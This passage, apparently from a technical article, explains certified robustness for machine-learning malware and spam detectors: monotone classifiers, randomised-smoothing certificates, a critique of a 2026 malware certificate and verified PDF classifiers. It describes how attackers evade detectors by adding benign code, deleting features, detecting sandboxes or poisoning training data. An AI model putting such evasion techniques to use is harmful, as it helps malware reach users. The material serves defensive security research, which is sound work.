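In a separate test, an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded the ordinary versions between 96.5% and 100% of the time by adding code from benign apps. None of the attacks evaded a monotone version. The theorem guarantees this result, so it only confirms that the programs work as designed. When Herzog and colleagues made only the output weights of the neural network non-negative, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, because added features could lower the values in earlier layers.

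MalSets also benefits from reading every feature, including those that first appear after training. The other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features. With that list, Herzog and colleagues found that for 32% of malware, some benign app had all of the same features and more. A monotone detector can't catch such malware without also flagging the benign app. With all features, the share fell to 3%.

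In another experiment, the attacker modified every malicious app, and the modified apps entered the monthly training data. MalSets kept its F1 score of 38.4. The best ordinary detector scored 36.7 if the attacker stopped as soon as an app passed, and 34.1 if the attacker continued until the app was also unlikely to be selected for labelling. MalSets was therefore the best detector against additions, as well as the only one in its class with both a proof and competitive accuracy. Without an attacker, it scored nearly 10 points lower than its own ordinary version.

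### Voting over random flips

Randomised smoothing protects against both adding and removing features, but only up to a limited number of flips. The detector makes many copies of an item's vector, flips each bit in each copy with a fixed probability, classifies the copies and reports the majority verdict. Changing a few bits of the original vector has a limited effect on the copies, and therefore on the vote.

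*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate the limit. Suppose the flip probability is 0.2, the filter flags a share s of the copies, and the spammer deletes "link". The deletion lowers the share of copies containing "link" from 80% to 20% and leaves the distribution of the other words unchanged.

In the worst case, the flagged copies are the ones that become rarer. They include all the copies with "link", whose share falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the remaining s − 0.8 comes from copies without it, which become four times as common. After the deletion, the flagged share is therefore at least

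0.2 + 4(s − 0.8)

This exceeds one half if s is above 87.5%. The same applies to every other single flip, so a vote above 87.5% certifies the verdict against any one flip. Certifying it against two flips requires a vote above 96.9%, and certifying it against three requires a vote above 99.2%.

The five-word filter is small enough that its vote can be calculated exactly. It flags 91.1% of the random copies of "free, prize, link", which is enough to certify one flip but not two. If the spammer deletes "link", the formula guarantees a vote of at least 64.5%, and the actual vote is 68.9%. If the spammer also deletes "free", the vote falls to 31% and the message gets through.

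The certificate uses only the votes, so it works for any classifier. With many features, an operator has to estimate the share from a sample of copies, and the certificate then holds with a stated confidence. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) used a million copies per item in most experiments, at 99% confidence.

The basic method would be useless for malware vectors, which are mostly zeros. Flipping 1% of Drebin's 545,000 features would add about 5,450 random features to an app, many times more than it originally had. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use a low probability for turning zeros into ones and a higher one for turning ones into zeros. Their calculation is also fast because it depends only on the number of flips to be certified, not on the length of the vector.

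In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues used probabilities of 0.01 for additions and 0.6 for deletions, and a vote of 99.7% certified ten deletions but only three additions. This trade-off is awkward for malware detection, where additions are usually the easier change. They also found additions especially hard to certify in their own work on graphs and images. A monotone classifier withstands any number of additions but gives no protection against deletions.

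### A malware certificate that doesn't hold

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, applied smoothing to a detector with 2,381 EMBER features. For each program, the detector makes 50 altered copies and takes a vote. To make a copy, it sets a random 20% of the feature groups to zero and adds random noise to 10% of the features in the rest. Giri and colleagues then calculate a certified radius,

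R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Any change to the vector with a length below R supposedly leaves the verdict unchanged.

The formula comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which proves it for normally distributed noise added to every feature. The proof does not apply to Giri's detector, which keeps the exact value of any given feature in about 72% of the copies, since 80% keep the feature's group and 90% of those add no noise to the feature. For example, a classifier might answer "benign" only if a certain feature is exactly 0.1. If the original value is 0, practically every copy gets the verdict "malicious", and the formula gives a positive radius. If an attacker then changes the value to 0.1, about 72% of the copies get the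 verdict "benign", even though the change may be well within that radius.

Even a valid radius of this size would be of little use for binary features. With σ = 0.3 and 50 unanimous votes, R is about 0.28, but flipping a single bit moves the input a distance of 1.

Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes its code but preserves its function. The ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten programs and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so smoothing had little room to improve detection. A clear difference appeared only when they also added artificial noise to the feature vectors. With noise in 40% of the feature groups, the ordinary detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%. This shows that training on random noise helps a detector tolerate random noise, but the experiment doesn't test the detector against an attacker who chooses the changes deliberately.

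### Verified PDF classifiers

A proof can also follow the structure of the files. Chen and colleagues treat a PDF as a tree and count how many of the subtrees directly under its root an attacker has changed. They then train classifiers to satisfy properties such as these:

- If a PDF is malicious, inserting anything within one subtree doesn't make the classifier accept it.
- If a PDF is malicious, deleting any part of one subtree doesn't make the classifier accept it.

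The number of possible insertions grows exponentially with the number of paths in a subtree, which can be large, so testing them one by one is impractical. A verifier instead calculates a lower bound on the score for all of them together. In the five-word filter, "meeting" and "invoice" could form one subtree. Each can be 0 or 1, and their negative weights add up to −3, so the score of the spam message can't fall below 4 − 3 = 1, whichever of the two words are inserted. For a neural network, a verifier can compute such ranges layer by layer, but the bound may be too low, so the verifier can fail to prove a property that holds.

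The deletion property covers harmless files that no attacker would send, such as a PDF whose malicious script was deleted along with the /OpenAction subtree. Tong and colleagues excluded such files by fixing conserved features, but Chen and colleagues allow them as long as the classifier doesn't raise more false alarms on benign PDFs. Chen and colleagues allow changes in only one subtree at a time, because wider properties would be harder to satisfy without flagging benign PDFs.

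Neither property applies when an attacker moves an exploit from the opening action to a page, because the move changes two subtrees. The attack on Chen's monotone classifier made this move. It didn't contradict that classifier's guarantee, because a move involves a deletion as well as an addition. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that training for verified properties made evasion harder for attackers who used changes the properties didn't cover.

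### Attackers outside the stated class

An operator who relies on a proof has to judge whether real attackers will stay within its assumptions. Microsoft says that attackers can't evade monotone malware models by adding clean features but could do so by removing malicious ones. The attacks that hid Android permissions or respelled names in PDFs already remove such features from the feature vector.

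Some of the assumptions also depend on who the attacker is. Gimenez's 40 features are hard to change for someone who has bought finished malware, but the malware's author can rewrite the source code. Incer and colleagues assume that removing an import or a file operation takes real work, but they record file operations by running the program in a sandbox. Malware that detects the sandbox and does nothing there could remove all the file-operation features at once.

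A proof of robustness to added features applies to the trained classifier, whatever data it was trained on, so it doesn't protect against tampering with the training data either. Herzog and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant malicious-looking features in benign apps, so that a monotone detector learns to ignore those features or starts flagging harmless software.
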